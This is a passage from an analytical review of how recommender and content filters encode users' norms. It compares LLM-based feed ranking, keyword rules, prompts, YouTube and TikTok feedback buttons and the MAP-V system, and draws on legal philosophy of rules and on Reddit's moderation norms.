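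The researchers then put their instructions into prompts for GPT-4. On 200 posts it had not been tuned on, the model's totals correlated well with the human ones (0.75) and differed from them by about 1.2 points on average. Its ratings of individual attitudes were less reliable. For support for undemocratic practices, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters slightly less than chance would predict. The raters had given 99 per cent of the posts the lowest score, 1, so a program that always answered 1 would have matched them 99 per cent of the time. GPT-4 matched them 72.5 per cent of the time. An error of that kind barely affects a total of eight ratings, but it would matter a great deal to someone whose policy concerned only that one attitude.

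In a second experiment with 558 people, the feed ranked by GPT-4's ratings reduced hostility by 5.5 points compared with the engagement feed, and the feed ranked by human ratings reduced it by 5.9. The model's ratings therefore had about the same effect as the human ones. In both experiments the effect was clearest among people with weak party loyalties.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) moved the test to people's real feeds on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension intercepted each batch of posts before it appeared and picked out the political ones. GPT-3.5 then labeled which of the eight attitudes each of these posts expressed, and the extension acted on any post with four or more.

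In one experiment, with 727 participants, the extension moved such posts down by their position times their score times ten, so a post in third place that expressed five attitudes fell 150 places. The post remained in the feed, but users typically viewed 94 posts a day, so most would never scroll that far. In a separate experiment, with 529 participants, the extension inserted more such posts. Both experiments lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three days as a baseline.

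Pushing the posts down cut the number that people saw by 91 per cent. Their feelings towards the other party became 2.11 degrees warmer than a control group's on a 100-degree scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding such posts made feelings 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval only just excludes zero, but the two experiments support each other because the effects are similar in size and opposite in direction. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party.

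People also reported less anger and sadness while reading the reduced feed, though not in the survey afterwards. Visits, likes and reposts did not change significantly. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The participants were Americans who identified with a party, used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of political content. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it is unclear how long the change lasted. The participants did not write the policy or say whether they agreed with it, so the experiment did not test whether the feed matched anyone's wishes. It is still good evidence that a written policy can run on a live feed and affect the feed's readers.

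A longer trial had more mixed results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 desktop users to a control group or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms, which changed their feeds on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US election. The paper concludes that promoting "bridging" content, which appeals to people across political divides, can improve some social outcomes without necessarily hurting engagement. However, it found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and users reported more negative experiences on social media. The trial compared whole algorithms, so it cannot show how much a written policy contributed. It does suggest caution about expecting a two-degree change after one week to grow.

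Other researchers have begun to let users choose the values. Sato describes two systems published in 2026, Alexandria and Value Alignment, in which a language model predicts the attributes of each post and reorders the feed to suit the user's specified preferences.

### Cost, delay and inconsistent verdicts

Kaplow's argument for rules was that someone has to work out what a standard requires in every new case. A written policy is worded like a standard, but a language model can work out what it requires. This answers Kaplow's argument only if the model is cheap enough to run on every case.

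Running the model for Puffin cost an estimated $20 to $30 per creator per week, or $1,040 to $1,560 a year, and the researchers had to limit the tool to each creator's latest 1,000 comments at the start. Promptimizer runs each batch of five comments through the model five times, which averages one call per comment. X gathers more than a thousand candidates to fill one feed, so the same method would make more than a thousand calls every time somebody opened the app.

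This price is for a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and is a poor guide to the price of later models. A designer can also lower the cost by having the model judge fewer posts. Piccardi and colleagues first ran a small, fast classifier to find the political posts. X sent about 30 posts in each batch, excluding advertisements, and roughly a third were political, so GPT-3.5 judged only about ten. A platform that applies the same policy to everybody can rate each post once and reuse the rating for every user. A parent's private policy doesn't allow this, because ratings made under other policies don't apply to it.

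Jia and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, suggest training a smaller model to imitate the language model's verdicts, which would bring the cost per item close to that of an ordinary ranking model. But the smaller model would have learned the old policy, so somebody would have to retrain it each time the parent edited the text. That would make the policy harder to change, and easy editing was one of the main reasons to write it down.

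Delay is a problem even when the price is acceptable. In the experiment on X, the extension took about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. The control group had the same delay, which made the comparison fair. The numbers of visits and likes were unchanged, but the experiment did not compare the slower feed with the normal one, and a platform would want that comparison. AgentRecommender has to open eight extra pages for each list. Sato's answer is to store the lists of related items that the browser has already received during normal use and search those instead. This removes the wait for the platform to send those pages, but the model still has to make its nine choices one after another.

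A language model can also give different verdicts on the same item at different times, and its verdict may depend on which other items are in the batch. Taking the majority verdict from several runs helps if the errors are random. Suppose each run is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two single runs on the same item would then disagree 32 per cent of the time. A majority of five would be right about 94 per cent of the time, and two such majorities would disagree about 11 per cent of the time. Storing the first verdict and reusing it takes less computation and is consistent, but it preserves any mistake in that verdict.

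Voting makes errors more likely when the model misinterprets the policy. If it classifies the war drama as a harmless history film in four runs out of five, a single run still catches the drama 20 per cent of the time, but the majority vote catches it only about 6 per cent of the time. The verdicts then look reassuringly consistent, and Promptimizer, which looks for split votes when it chooses what to ask about, would probably never ask the parent about that film. The parent would have to find the mistake by watching what gets through.

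## Which method catches more unwanted items and wrongly removes fewer

A parent who finds the war drama in the child's slate knows that the filter missed one film. To judge the filter, the parent also needs to know how many others it missed and how many harmless films it removed. Researchers usually measure these errors with recall and precision.

### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of unwanted items that a filter removes, so under-blocking lowers it. Precision is the share of removed items that the norm's author wanted removed, so over-blocking lowers it.

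recall = rightly removed / (rightly removed + missed)

precision = rightly removed / (rightly removed + wrongly removed)

In the film example, the parent wants to remove the slasher (A) and the graphic war drama (C) and keep the other four films.

| Rule | Films removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the studio that made A | A, D | 50% | 50% |
| Block Horror | A, B | 50% | 50% |
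| Block Horror and war | A, B, C | 67% | 100% |
| Block war, and block Horror unless it is also Comedy | A, C | 100% | 100% |
| Block everything | All six | 33% | 100% |

Many papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Blocking horror scores 0.5, and blocking both horror and war scores 0.8. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a parent who would give up several comedies to avoid one slasher.

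Two filters with the same precision can remove very different numbers of harmless items. A filter that removes two films, one of them harmless, has a precision of 50 per cent, and so does a filter that removes twenty films, ten of them harmless.

Constrained optimisation does not appear in the comparisons below because it takes the unsuitability scores as given.

### The same content from another source

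A rule that lists sources misses the same kind of content from unlisted sources. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for the non-profit Mozilla, examined this problem on YouTube. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined which of YouTube's own signals the button sent. In a control group, the button sent nothing.

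Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 volunteers, who received almost 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of the volunteers rejected any videos, and they rejected 30,314 in total.

Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person, which produced about 163 million pairs. A recommendation counted as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Research assistants judged 44,434 of the pairs, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the rest. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the rate of bad recommendations in the control group at about 2.3 per cent.

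| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These percentages come from Mozilla's summary of the audit and compare each group with the control group. They cover only the pairs that the research assistants judged, and Mozilla had selected most of those pairs to include many likely matches. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how the buttons compare than of what happens in a typical feed.

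The percentages are similar to recall because they estimate how much of the unwanted material disappeared. The audit did not count the wanted videos that also disappeared, so it had no measure like precision, and a button that removed every video about a subject would have scored very well.

In the audit, Mozilla also had to guess what each person objected to. One volunteer rejected a video about horror films with twist endings, and YouTube later recommended a video from the same channel about scary opening scenes. Mozilla counted this as a bad recommendation, but someone who wanted to avoid having endings spoiled might have been happy to watch it. Mozilla acknowledges that a single rejection may not justify suppressing a whole topic.

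YouTube made a similar point in its reply, which 9to5Google quotes and Gizmodo attributes to spokesperson Elena Hernandez. She said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable objection to judging a channel block by how many similar videos remain. It also confirms that a parent cannot exclude a topic by blocking one channel.

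The reply does not explain why blocked channels came back. In the control group, about 0.4 per cent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. After volunteers clicked "Don't recommend channel", the figure was about 0.1 per cent, but a hard constraint would have reduced it to zero. Some volunteers may have found the channel again through a search and watched it, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case. Kuaishou also kept showing people videos they had already flagged, which suggests that the problem is not limited to YouTube.

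Similar videos also came from other channels. After one volunteer rejected a video of live webcams in Ukraine, YouTube recommended one about dead Russian soldiers from a channel called War Shock. Even so, the channel button reduced similar videos from other channels more than any other button. Mozilla suggests this may be because people who saw less of a channel clicked on fewer videos of that kind, which changed YouTube's estimate of their interests.

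Mozilla recommended that YouTube warn users that content from similar channels might still appear, and let them exclude keywords and types of content. These exclusions would still be fixed rules, but they would depend less on knowing every source in advance.

### What happens when people keep pressing the button

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) ranked the buttons very differently from Mozilla's audit. The experiment used automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then repeatedly used one method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. In Mozilla's audit, the same button prevented 11 per cent of bad recommendations.

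After pressing the button, Mozilla's volunteers could still watch videos like the one they had rejected, or press YouTube's own buttons as well. The automated accounts pressed the same button whenever they found a video from a channel on the topic's list, and watched nothing in between. Liu and colleagues cite these differences as reasons for running a controlled test. The results suggest that "Not interested" can be very effective for people who use it persistently and don't watch similar videos.

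However, none of the methods significantly reduced the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays. Mozilla also found a weaker effect there than on the homepage, possibly because YouTube gives the current video more weight than past feedback.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested what happens when someone starts watching the unwanted topic again. They ran TikTok's app on simulated phones and trained accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They copied each account's viewing history to new accounts so they could treat otherwise identical accounts differently. Some copies skipped every video, while others watched videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested".

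Both kinds of signal reduced the topic's share of the feed. In most cases the button reduced it more, even though the accounts that used it had also watched the videos, which TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting and began to watch the topic again. The topic then dominated many of their feeds, more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting.

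TikTok's button therefore works as a soft constraint that later viewing can outweigh. If a parent marked several horror videos as unwanted and the child then watched a few more, TikTok could start recommending horror again. A fixed rule against the same videos, such as a keyword filter, would not weaken in this way, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test how well TikTok's keyword filters work.

A control also catches nothing if people do not use it. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44 per cent did not know that YouTube's "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 82.8 per cent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46 per cent of everyone surveyed. On TikTok, the equivalent button was in the "Share" menu or appeared after a long press on the video. Mozilla's one-click button more than doubled the amount of feedback people gave when the analysis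 left out the heaviest users.

All these results may soon be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings stayed valid only briefly. Mozilla's percentages describe YouTube in 2022 and may not hold in 2026. The difference between blocking a source and blocking a topic is likely to last longer because it doesn't depend on how YouTube's model works.

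### The same meaning in other words

A keyword rule has the same weakness as a source list, because an author can spell the word differently. Suppose each letter of "gore" has one look-alike symbol, and an author may write each letter once, twice or three times. Each letter then has six forms, so the word has 6⁴ = 1,296 spellings. A programmer can write one pattern that matches all of them instead of listing each one.

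*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool with such patterns built in, made for people who cannot program. The tool can recognise repeated letters, mixed capitals, look-alike characters, plurals and different tenses. The researchers added this ability because earlier work had found that people struggle to anticipate all the variants that get past a word filter.

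Even better patterns miss items that use different words. One person who tried the tool found it easy to list profanities but could not think which words would identify violence. Another said a rule might need a thousand words to cover an idea that a language model could recognize from ten.

Authors can also keep the text harmless and put the unwanted material in a picture. In a later trial of a filter for Chinese social media, one participant complained about posts with normal text and borderline sexual cover images. Neither a keyword rule nor a language model that reads only text can catch these posts.

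### Labels, rules and prompts compared

Wang and colleagues, three of whom later built Promptimizer, compared the methods most directly. They recruited 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, and asked them to imagine running a YouTube channel whose videos about gun control had attracted many comments. Each participant first marked 100 real comments to keep or remove, and the researchers tested that person's filters against these decisions.

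Participants then built a filter with each of three tools, in random order, and had 15 minutes for each:

- The labelling tool asked them to judge the comments it was least sure about and trained a simple classifier on the answers.
- The rule tool removed comments that contained the phrases they listed. It suggested related phrases, and a rule could require phrases from two lists and include an exception.
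- The prompt tool let them describe unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they wished, and a GPT-4 model from November 2023 applied the description.

The paper reports the differences between the finished filters, shown here in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules minus labels | +9.7* | −2.7 | −0.4 |
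| Prompts minus labels | +7.4 | +20.5* | −0.3 |
| Prompts minus rules | −2.3 | +23.2* | +0.1 |

Participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments on average, so with recall 23 points higher, prompts caught about eight more unwanted comments than rules did. This is a large improvement for 15 minutes' work, and it is consistent with the case for written policies.

Accuracy, the share of all comments that a filter classifies correctly, was almost the same for prompts and rules. So if prompts caught eight more unwanted comments, they must also have wrongly removed about eight more of the 65 that participants wanted to keep. This estimate is rough because it uses averages, but it shows how two filters with similar precision can over-block to very different extents.

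Whether prompts or rules did better therefore depends on whether missing unwanted items or removing harmless ones is the worse mistake. One participant preferred a filter that removed too much because there would always be other posts to read. Another wanted to avoid an echo chamber and would rather see some unpleasant comments than lose harmless ones. A parent worried about graphic violence would probably prefer the filter that removes too much.

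The labelling tool did worst overall, with lower precision than rules and much lower recall than prompts. This suggests that a few minutes of labelling is not enough to produce a good filter. It is weaker evidence against learned constraints in general, because the tool used a simple classifier and people reviewed only about 133 examples on average.

### Easy to start, hard to improve

Prompts also produced results fastest. On average, participants reached 95 per cent of their best F1 score within five minutes and 95 per cent of their best recall within seven. They made fewer changes after that, and the filters improved little.

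Rules caught more comments than prompts throughout the 15 minutes. The gap in recall was 27.7 points after five minutes and 23.2 points at the end. More time might have narrowed the gap further, but the change is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

Precision was harder to improve with all three tools. With prompts and rules, participants usually added new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing existing ones, because narrowing took more thought. A filter built this way catches more unwanted comments over time but keeps removing harmless ones by mistake.

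With prompts, participants also had trouble finding out why the filter made mistakes. GPT-4 removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and one participant could only guess that it had classified the comment as harmful. Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and GPT-4 still let it through. Several people found that GPT-4 could not distinguish a mild insult from a serious attack, however they worded the description.

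Many participants responded by making their prompts more like the other methods. Some listed forbidden words, hoping that GPT-4 would catch variants of those words without extending the list to other ideas. Others added examples of comments that the filter had misclassified. These prompts combined rules, examples and a written policy, which the experiment had been designed to keep separate.

People found different methods easiest depending on what they knew about their own preferences. Labelling was easiest for those who recognised unwanted comments but could not describe them. Prompts suited people with a clear, general aim, such as removing hate speech, and rules suited those avoiding a particular subject. One participant said that after a bombing that affected her personally, she would want a short list of words related to it.

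When participants ranked the tools for everyday use, none was significantly more popular than the others. They found labelling less demanding and less frustrating than writing rules or prompts. But people building a filter with prompts reviewed 53 comments on average, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labels, which matters if the comments are upsetting to read.

The experiment was limited to English comments about one political subject, and most participants were students. Newer language models may follow a description more closely than the 2023 version of GPT-4. The participants wrote every filter themselves, so the experiment does not show what an expert could achieve with rules.

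### Harmless items that resemble unwanted ones

A genre rule wrongly blocks harmless films in the genre, such as the ghost comedy in Horror. A language model applying a written policy can make a similar mistake by extending a dislike to harmless items that seem related to it. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-association. In its example, a user dislikes promotions that cause anxiety about technology, and the model blocks an educational post about a framework for how technology develops.

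To measure the problem, the researchers collected 473 deliberately confusing posts from Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle platform. They invented three users with different dislikes. One set of posts contained related but different concepts, another depended on emotional tone, and a third had images that did not match the text. Experts decided that a good filter would remove 92 of the posts and keep 381.

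The researchers compared a keyword filter, a text-only language model that reproduced DiscomfortFilter's method, and their own system, MAP-V. They also tested MAP-V without images and a version in which a single model made the whole decision from both text and images.

| Filter | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 19 | 63 | 73 | 23% | 21% |
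| Language model, text only | 68 | 202 | 24 | 25% | 74% |
| Single model, text and images | 80 | 324 | 12 | 20% | 87% |
| MAP-V without images | 13 | 6 | 79 | 68% | 14% |
| MAP-V | 80 | 52 | 12 | 61% | 87% |

The keyword filter did little better than chance. It removed 82 posts, and removing 82 at random would have caught about 16 of the unwanted ones, only three fewer than the filter caught. On posts like these, the words are almost no help in predicting whether the user would object.

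The text-only language model caught far more unwanted posts than the keyword filter, but it also wrongly removed more than three times as many harmless ones. A filter that removed nothing would have made 92 mistakes, all of them missed posts. The keyword filter made 136 mistakes and the text-only language model made 226. Switching from keywords to this model would have helped only someone who thought missing an unwanted post was much worse than removing a harmless one.

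MAP-V made 64 mistakes and did better than the keyword filter on both measures. It was the only filter in the table to combine high recall with moderately high precision.

### How MAP-V limits over-association

MAP-V divides the work among several models. When a user complains about a post, one model turns the complaint into a specific rule. Its instructions tell it to avoid broad rules such as "block anime" and to name the kind of anime the user objects to. The user can edit the rule before it takes effect.

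When a new post arrives, a second model describes its image by listing visible features such as objects, actions, text and style. It must leave a field blank rather than guess. A third model, the judge, receives this description, the post's text and the user's rules.

The judge may block a post only if it can point to something in the text or image description that matches a rule. It must not rely on background knowledge or on what a title seems to imply. It also must not take names literally, so a post about a programme called *Shameless* does not break a rule against insults. If the feed shows only the beginning of a post, the judge must not assume the rest is worthless.

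These restrictions make over-association less likely, but they also make the judge depend on having enough evidence. Without images, it wrongly removed only 6 posts but missed 79 of the 92 unwanted ones. Only 15 of the 92 unwanted posts were in the set with mismatched images, so the judge needed images for many other posts too.

Adding images to a single model had the opposite effect. The model caught as many unwanted posts as MAP-V but wrongly removed 324 of the 381 harmless ones, apparently because the images led it to make more speculative inferences. Zhang and colleagues credit MAP-V's division of labour with preventing this. They did not test a version that changed only the judge's instructions, so the strict wording of those instructions may account for much of the improvement.

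Facts are also hard to separate from inferences. In one of the paper's successful cases, MAP-V classified a couple's video diary about eating grilled fish as a hidden advertisement and blocked it. The evidence was images of tarot cards and insulated bags with cat ears, which seemed out of place in a restaurant. The decision may have been right, but it depended on guessing why the objects were there.

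MAP-V's remaining mistakes included some that a keyword filter might have made. It blocked a post about the film *Barbie* under a rule against online arguments, although the author was complaining about such arguments. It also missed a set of outfit photos, which experts thought broke a rule against content that makes people anxious about their appearance. The person modeling the outfits was extremely thin, but the text was cheerful and ordinary.

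The experts gave different verdicts on 100 of the 473 posts and settled them by discussion. They agreed on the other 79 per cent, but would have agreed on about 70 per cent by chance because each of them kept most posts. The users were invented, so nobody could say what they would have wanted. The same team built the benchmark and MAP-V, the system that did best on it, and chose posts that would expose the problems MAP-V was designed to solve.

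### From confusing posts to an ordinary feed

DiscomfortFilter's results depended heavily on which posts it was tested on. When people in its trial used it on their normal Zhihu feeds, 72 per cent of the items it hid were ones they wanted hidden. In the MAP-V benchmark, the figure for a reproduction of the method was 25 per cent. Unwanted items made up about a fifth of the posts in both cases, so their frequency does not explain the difference. The reproduction wrongly removed 53 per cent of harmless posts in the benchmark, compared with roughly 4 per cent for the original in the trial. Most harmless posts in a normal feed do not resemble anything the user dislikes.

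Precision also falls when unwanted items are rarer. If p is the share of items that are unwanted, R is recall and f is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly removes, then

precision = p × R / (p × R + (1 − p) × f)

On the benchmark, MAP-V caught 87 per cent of unwanted posts and wrongly removed 13.6 per cent of harmless ones. If those rates held in a feed where 1 per cent of posts were unwanted, only 6 per cent of the posts it removed would be unwanted. To keep that share (its precision) at 61 per cent, it could wrongly remove no more than about 0.6 per cent of harmless posts. Unwanted items can be rarer still, since most of the Kuaishou users who flagged any videos flagged less than 0.1 per cent of those they saw.

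Zhang and colleagues also tried MAP-V with 19 people on real feeds for seven days. It blocked 5,103 of 66,603 items, or 7.7 per cent. Even if all of those blocks had been wrong, MAP-V would have removed a smaller share of harmless posts than it did on the benchmark.

The paper gives a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 73 per cent for this trial, but both depend on what users chose to report. A block counted as correct unless the user appealed against it, and users appealed against 181. People who trusted the filter, or did not care about the hidden post, would not have appealed. An unwanted post counted as missed only if the user added a new rule in response. The paper reports that a random check afterwards supported these measures, but does not give the results.

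DiscomfortFilter's trial used a better method because participants judged a sample of both hidden and visible items. But neither trial ran a keyword filter on the same feeds, so the results don't show how many more mistakes a parent would make by relying on a list of words.

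## Whether a norm carries over to new items, users and situations

Most tests of filters use items much like the ones the filter's author had in mind. A parent who sets up a child's film account today will want the norm to hold next year, when the service has added films, a younger sibling also uses the account and the child needs films for homework.

### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have debated this problem for decades using an example from Hart's (1958) *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the meaning of "vehicle" and the doubtful ones its penumbra. People keep inventing things that fall into the penumbra, so a drafter cannot settle every case in advance. Somebody has to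 decide whether a toy car counts as a vehicle because the wording doesn't settle it.

Hart later called this feature of rules their open texture. He considered it an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule sensibly in unforeseen situations. Better drafting can reduce open texture but probably not remove it. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann held that language itself is necessarily open-textured. Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* compares his view with Hart's.

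A ban on Horror also has clear cases and borderline ones. It plainly covers a slasher film, but it is less clear whether it extends to a ghost comedy, a cartoon with a witch in it, or a documentary about the making of the slasher film.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core is less secure than Hart thought. In his example, some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is not at all clear that the rule should exclude it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, takes Fuller to mean that nobody can ever tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose.

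For the parent, a silent vampire film from the 1920s would be a case like Fuller's truck. It is certainly horror, but a modern child may just find it funny. If Hart is right, the parent needs help only with doubtful films and can leave the rest to the list. If Fuller is right, every film on the list needs a second look, so the list saves much less work.

### One film, several right answers

Both philosophers were asking which things a rule covers. A recommender has a further difficulty, because the right answer for the same film can change with the viewer and the occasion. Here is how one parent might judge two of the six films in four situations:

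| Situation | Ghost comedy | Graphic war drama |
|---|---|---|
| The child, alone, for fun | Allow | Refuse |
| The child, with a four-year-old in the room | Refuse | Refuse |
| A sixteen-year-old, for a history essay | Allow | Allow |
| The child, after two frightening films this week | Refuse | Refuse |

Nothing about the films differs from row to row. A static rule depends only on the item's attributes, whereas the parent's norm depends on more:

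static rule: verdict = r(item)

norm: verdict = n(item, user, purpose, place, history)

A rule of the first kind gives each film one verdict. If the parent would refuse a film in a share q of the situations in which it comes up, the best such rule is wrong in a share equal to the smaller of q and 1 − q. If the four situations are equally common, this rule is wrong half the time for the ghost comedy and a quarter of the time for the war drama. More detailed genres would not help, because the parent's verdict on the same film changes with the situation.

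The same limit applies to a learned constraint or a language model that receives only the film's description. But a static rule can depend on the user without any learning if a parent gives each child a separate profile with its own list. The viewer's purpose is harder to include, since a film service rarely knows why somebody is watching.

Sometimes the person receiving the recommendation is not the person the norm protects. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that suggests children's books to teachers. The teacher is the user, but the books go to the children, so the children and their parents also have a stake in the choice. A harrowing memoir might suit the teacher but be wrong for a class of seven-year-olds. The teacher's age and past ratings would not show whether the book is for the teacher or the class.

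### Counting the cells

IBM's film experiment used a 70-cell table, with seven age bands and ten genres. If the right answer also depends on which of five purposes and twenty countries applies, the table needs 7,000 cells. At ten seconds per cell, the first table takes about 12 minutes to fill in and the second takes more than 19 hours. Also recording how many frightening films the child has already seen that week (none, one, two, or more than two) raises the total to 28,000 cells.

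This is the best argument that norms are hard to list, but it overstates the work, because one rule can cover many cells. "No graphic violence for anyone under twelve" applies to every purpose and country, and a CP-net reduces the number of entries in the same way. In the simplest case, the value of each factor raises or lowers a film's acceptability by a fixed amount regardless of the other factors, so the norm needs only 7 + 10 + 5 + 20 = 42 numbers.

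Exceptions make a norm long. If homework makes a war film acceptable but not a slasher, one number for homework and one for each genre cannot express that. The length of a norm therefore depends on how often the factors interact, and the number of possible combinations gives only the worst case.

### Filling the gaps by similarity

A learned constraint does not need an example for every cell, because the model estimates the parent's view in the missing cells from similar cases. IBM's smallest teaching run had 5,000 questions, or about 71 for each of the 70 cells. If the same number of questions fell at random on 7,000 cells, about 49 per cent of the cells would get none, and the model would have to guess the parent's view in those situations.

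Suppose a parent gives the war drama an approval of 0.2 for fun and 0.9 for a history essay, and gives the slasher 0.1 for fun. A model that adds up separate effects learns that homework adds 0.7, so it predicts an approval of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for the slasher as homework. The parent would probably still say 0.1, because the slasher is violent like the war drama but teaches no history.

The park rule can go wrong in the same way. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020), a set of course notes on Hart, describes someone who looks for what past cases had in common and finds that they all involved four-wheeled things normally used on land, with room for a passenger. That test counts a wheelchair as a vehicle but excludes a helicopter. Similarity gives the right answer only when the features two cases share are the ones that matter to the norm.

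A model's design determines which cases it treats as similar. In IBM's film experiment, the system learned separate weights for each user, so it learned nothing about one twelve-year-old from the teacher's answers about another. The constraint carried over to new films, but a younger sibling would have started without one. A static table of ages and genres would have covered the sibling immediately and moved the older child to the next age band on the right birthday.

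### Labels of facts and labels of violations

A model also depends on the question people answered when they labeled its training data. To build a constraint, developers can ask people whether a film contains graphic violence, then block every film for which they say yes. This seems equivalent to asking whether the film breaks a rule against graphic violence.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people's judgements of whether an item breaks a rule differ from violations inferred from the features they say it has. The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and a policy for online comments. Each named three forbidden features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people judged each one in each of two conditions. In one, people saw no rule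 and only said which features were present, and the researchers counted any forbidden feature as a violation. In the other, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

People were consistently more lenient when they judged violations. The share who in effect found a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8 per cent of the meal images. Telling the first group the purpose of the judgement, for instance that the clothes should suit an office or school, did not remove the gap.

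The difference carried over to models. Those trained on the factual answers wrongly classified more cases as violations than those trained on direct judgements. Training on the factual answers reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

Suppose 60 per cent of parents say that a film contains graphic violence, but only 45 per cent say that it breaks a rule against graphic violence. A service that follows the majority would block the film if it asked parents what the film contains, but show it if it asked whether the film breaks the rule. Genres and content warnings describe what a film contains, so a rule based on them will tend to block films that parents would not judge to break the rule.

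This result supports learning from a teacher, since the teacher in IBM's method judges directly whether a choice is allowed. In the film experiment, however, the teacher's replies came from a fixed table, so they were factual labels with a rule applied afterwards. Balagopalan and colleagues also used fictional rules, which the people judging had not written. A parent who wrote a rule may apply it more strictly than a paid stranger would.

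### What Reddit's communities share

Researchers can use the discussion site Reddit to roughly measure how much norms vary, because volunteer moderators run each community, or subreddit. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits over ten months. For each subreddit, they trained a model to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran all 100 models on every removed comment to estimate whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed comments posted elsewhere.

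They identified eight norms that nearly all the communities enforced, including norms against racist abuse and personal attacks. Another 21 were specific to groups of communities, and 15 to individual ones. Moderators of r/askscience, for example, removed theories based on high-school science, and some communities removed comments that only said thank you. One of the eight shared norms was against opposing views about Donald Trump, but which views counted as opposing depended on the subreddit.

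A table of 44 norms for 100 communities would have 4,400 entries. The communities fell into six groups and four individual subreddits, so a designer could instead set the eight shared norms once, then 21 norms for each group and 15 for each individual subreddit, for a total of 194 decisions (8 + 126 + 60). On this evidence, a list of defaults with local exceptions could cover a large share of the variation.

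The real variation is probably messier. To find each group's norms, the researchers looked at comments that models inside the group would remove and models outside it would keep, so the method favoured norms that fitted the groups neatly. The models' average F1 score was also only 71.4 per cent, on data in which half the comments were removed ones. Three people read samples from 100 topics to identify the norm each one broke, but could not name a norm for 32 of them. Some of those topics may be noise from the models. Others may reflect norms that moderators apply consistently but outsiders cannot put into words, which is the case IBM's method was meant for.

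Written rules leave out much of what moderators do. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that most of the norms they identified did not appear in the communities' rules, and noted that about half of all subreddits have no published rules. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, examined 100,000 subreddits and found that rules, like the norms, depended on the community but had common characteristics across the site.

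A community may object strongly to spoilers, but if nobody has posted one there, a model trained on its removed comments has no example to learn from. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call norms that have not been broken in this way passive norms and describe them as possible blind spots. The same gap occurs in a parent's examples, because a parent who has never come across a film that glamorises self-harm will not think to mark one as unacceptable. A written policy can cover films of that kind before any are made.

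Differences between countries are harder to handle because some are legal. Burke and colleagues point out that requirements differ across legal regimes and cultures, which makes constraints difficult to state in a general form. Rossi and Mattei ask how one system could behave appropriately everywhere, and how its limits could change along with the community around it. A norm learned from parents in one country is evidence about parents there, so a service that applied it elsewhere would be assuming that parents in both places agree.

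### Language models and exceptions

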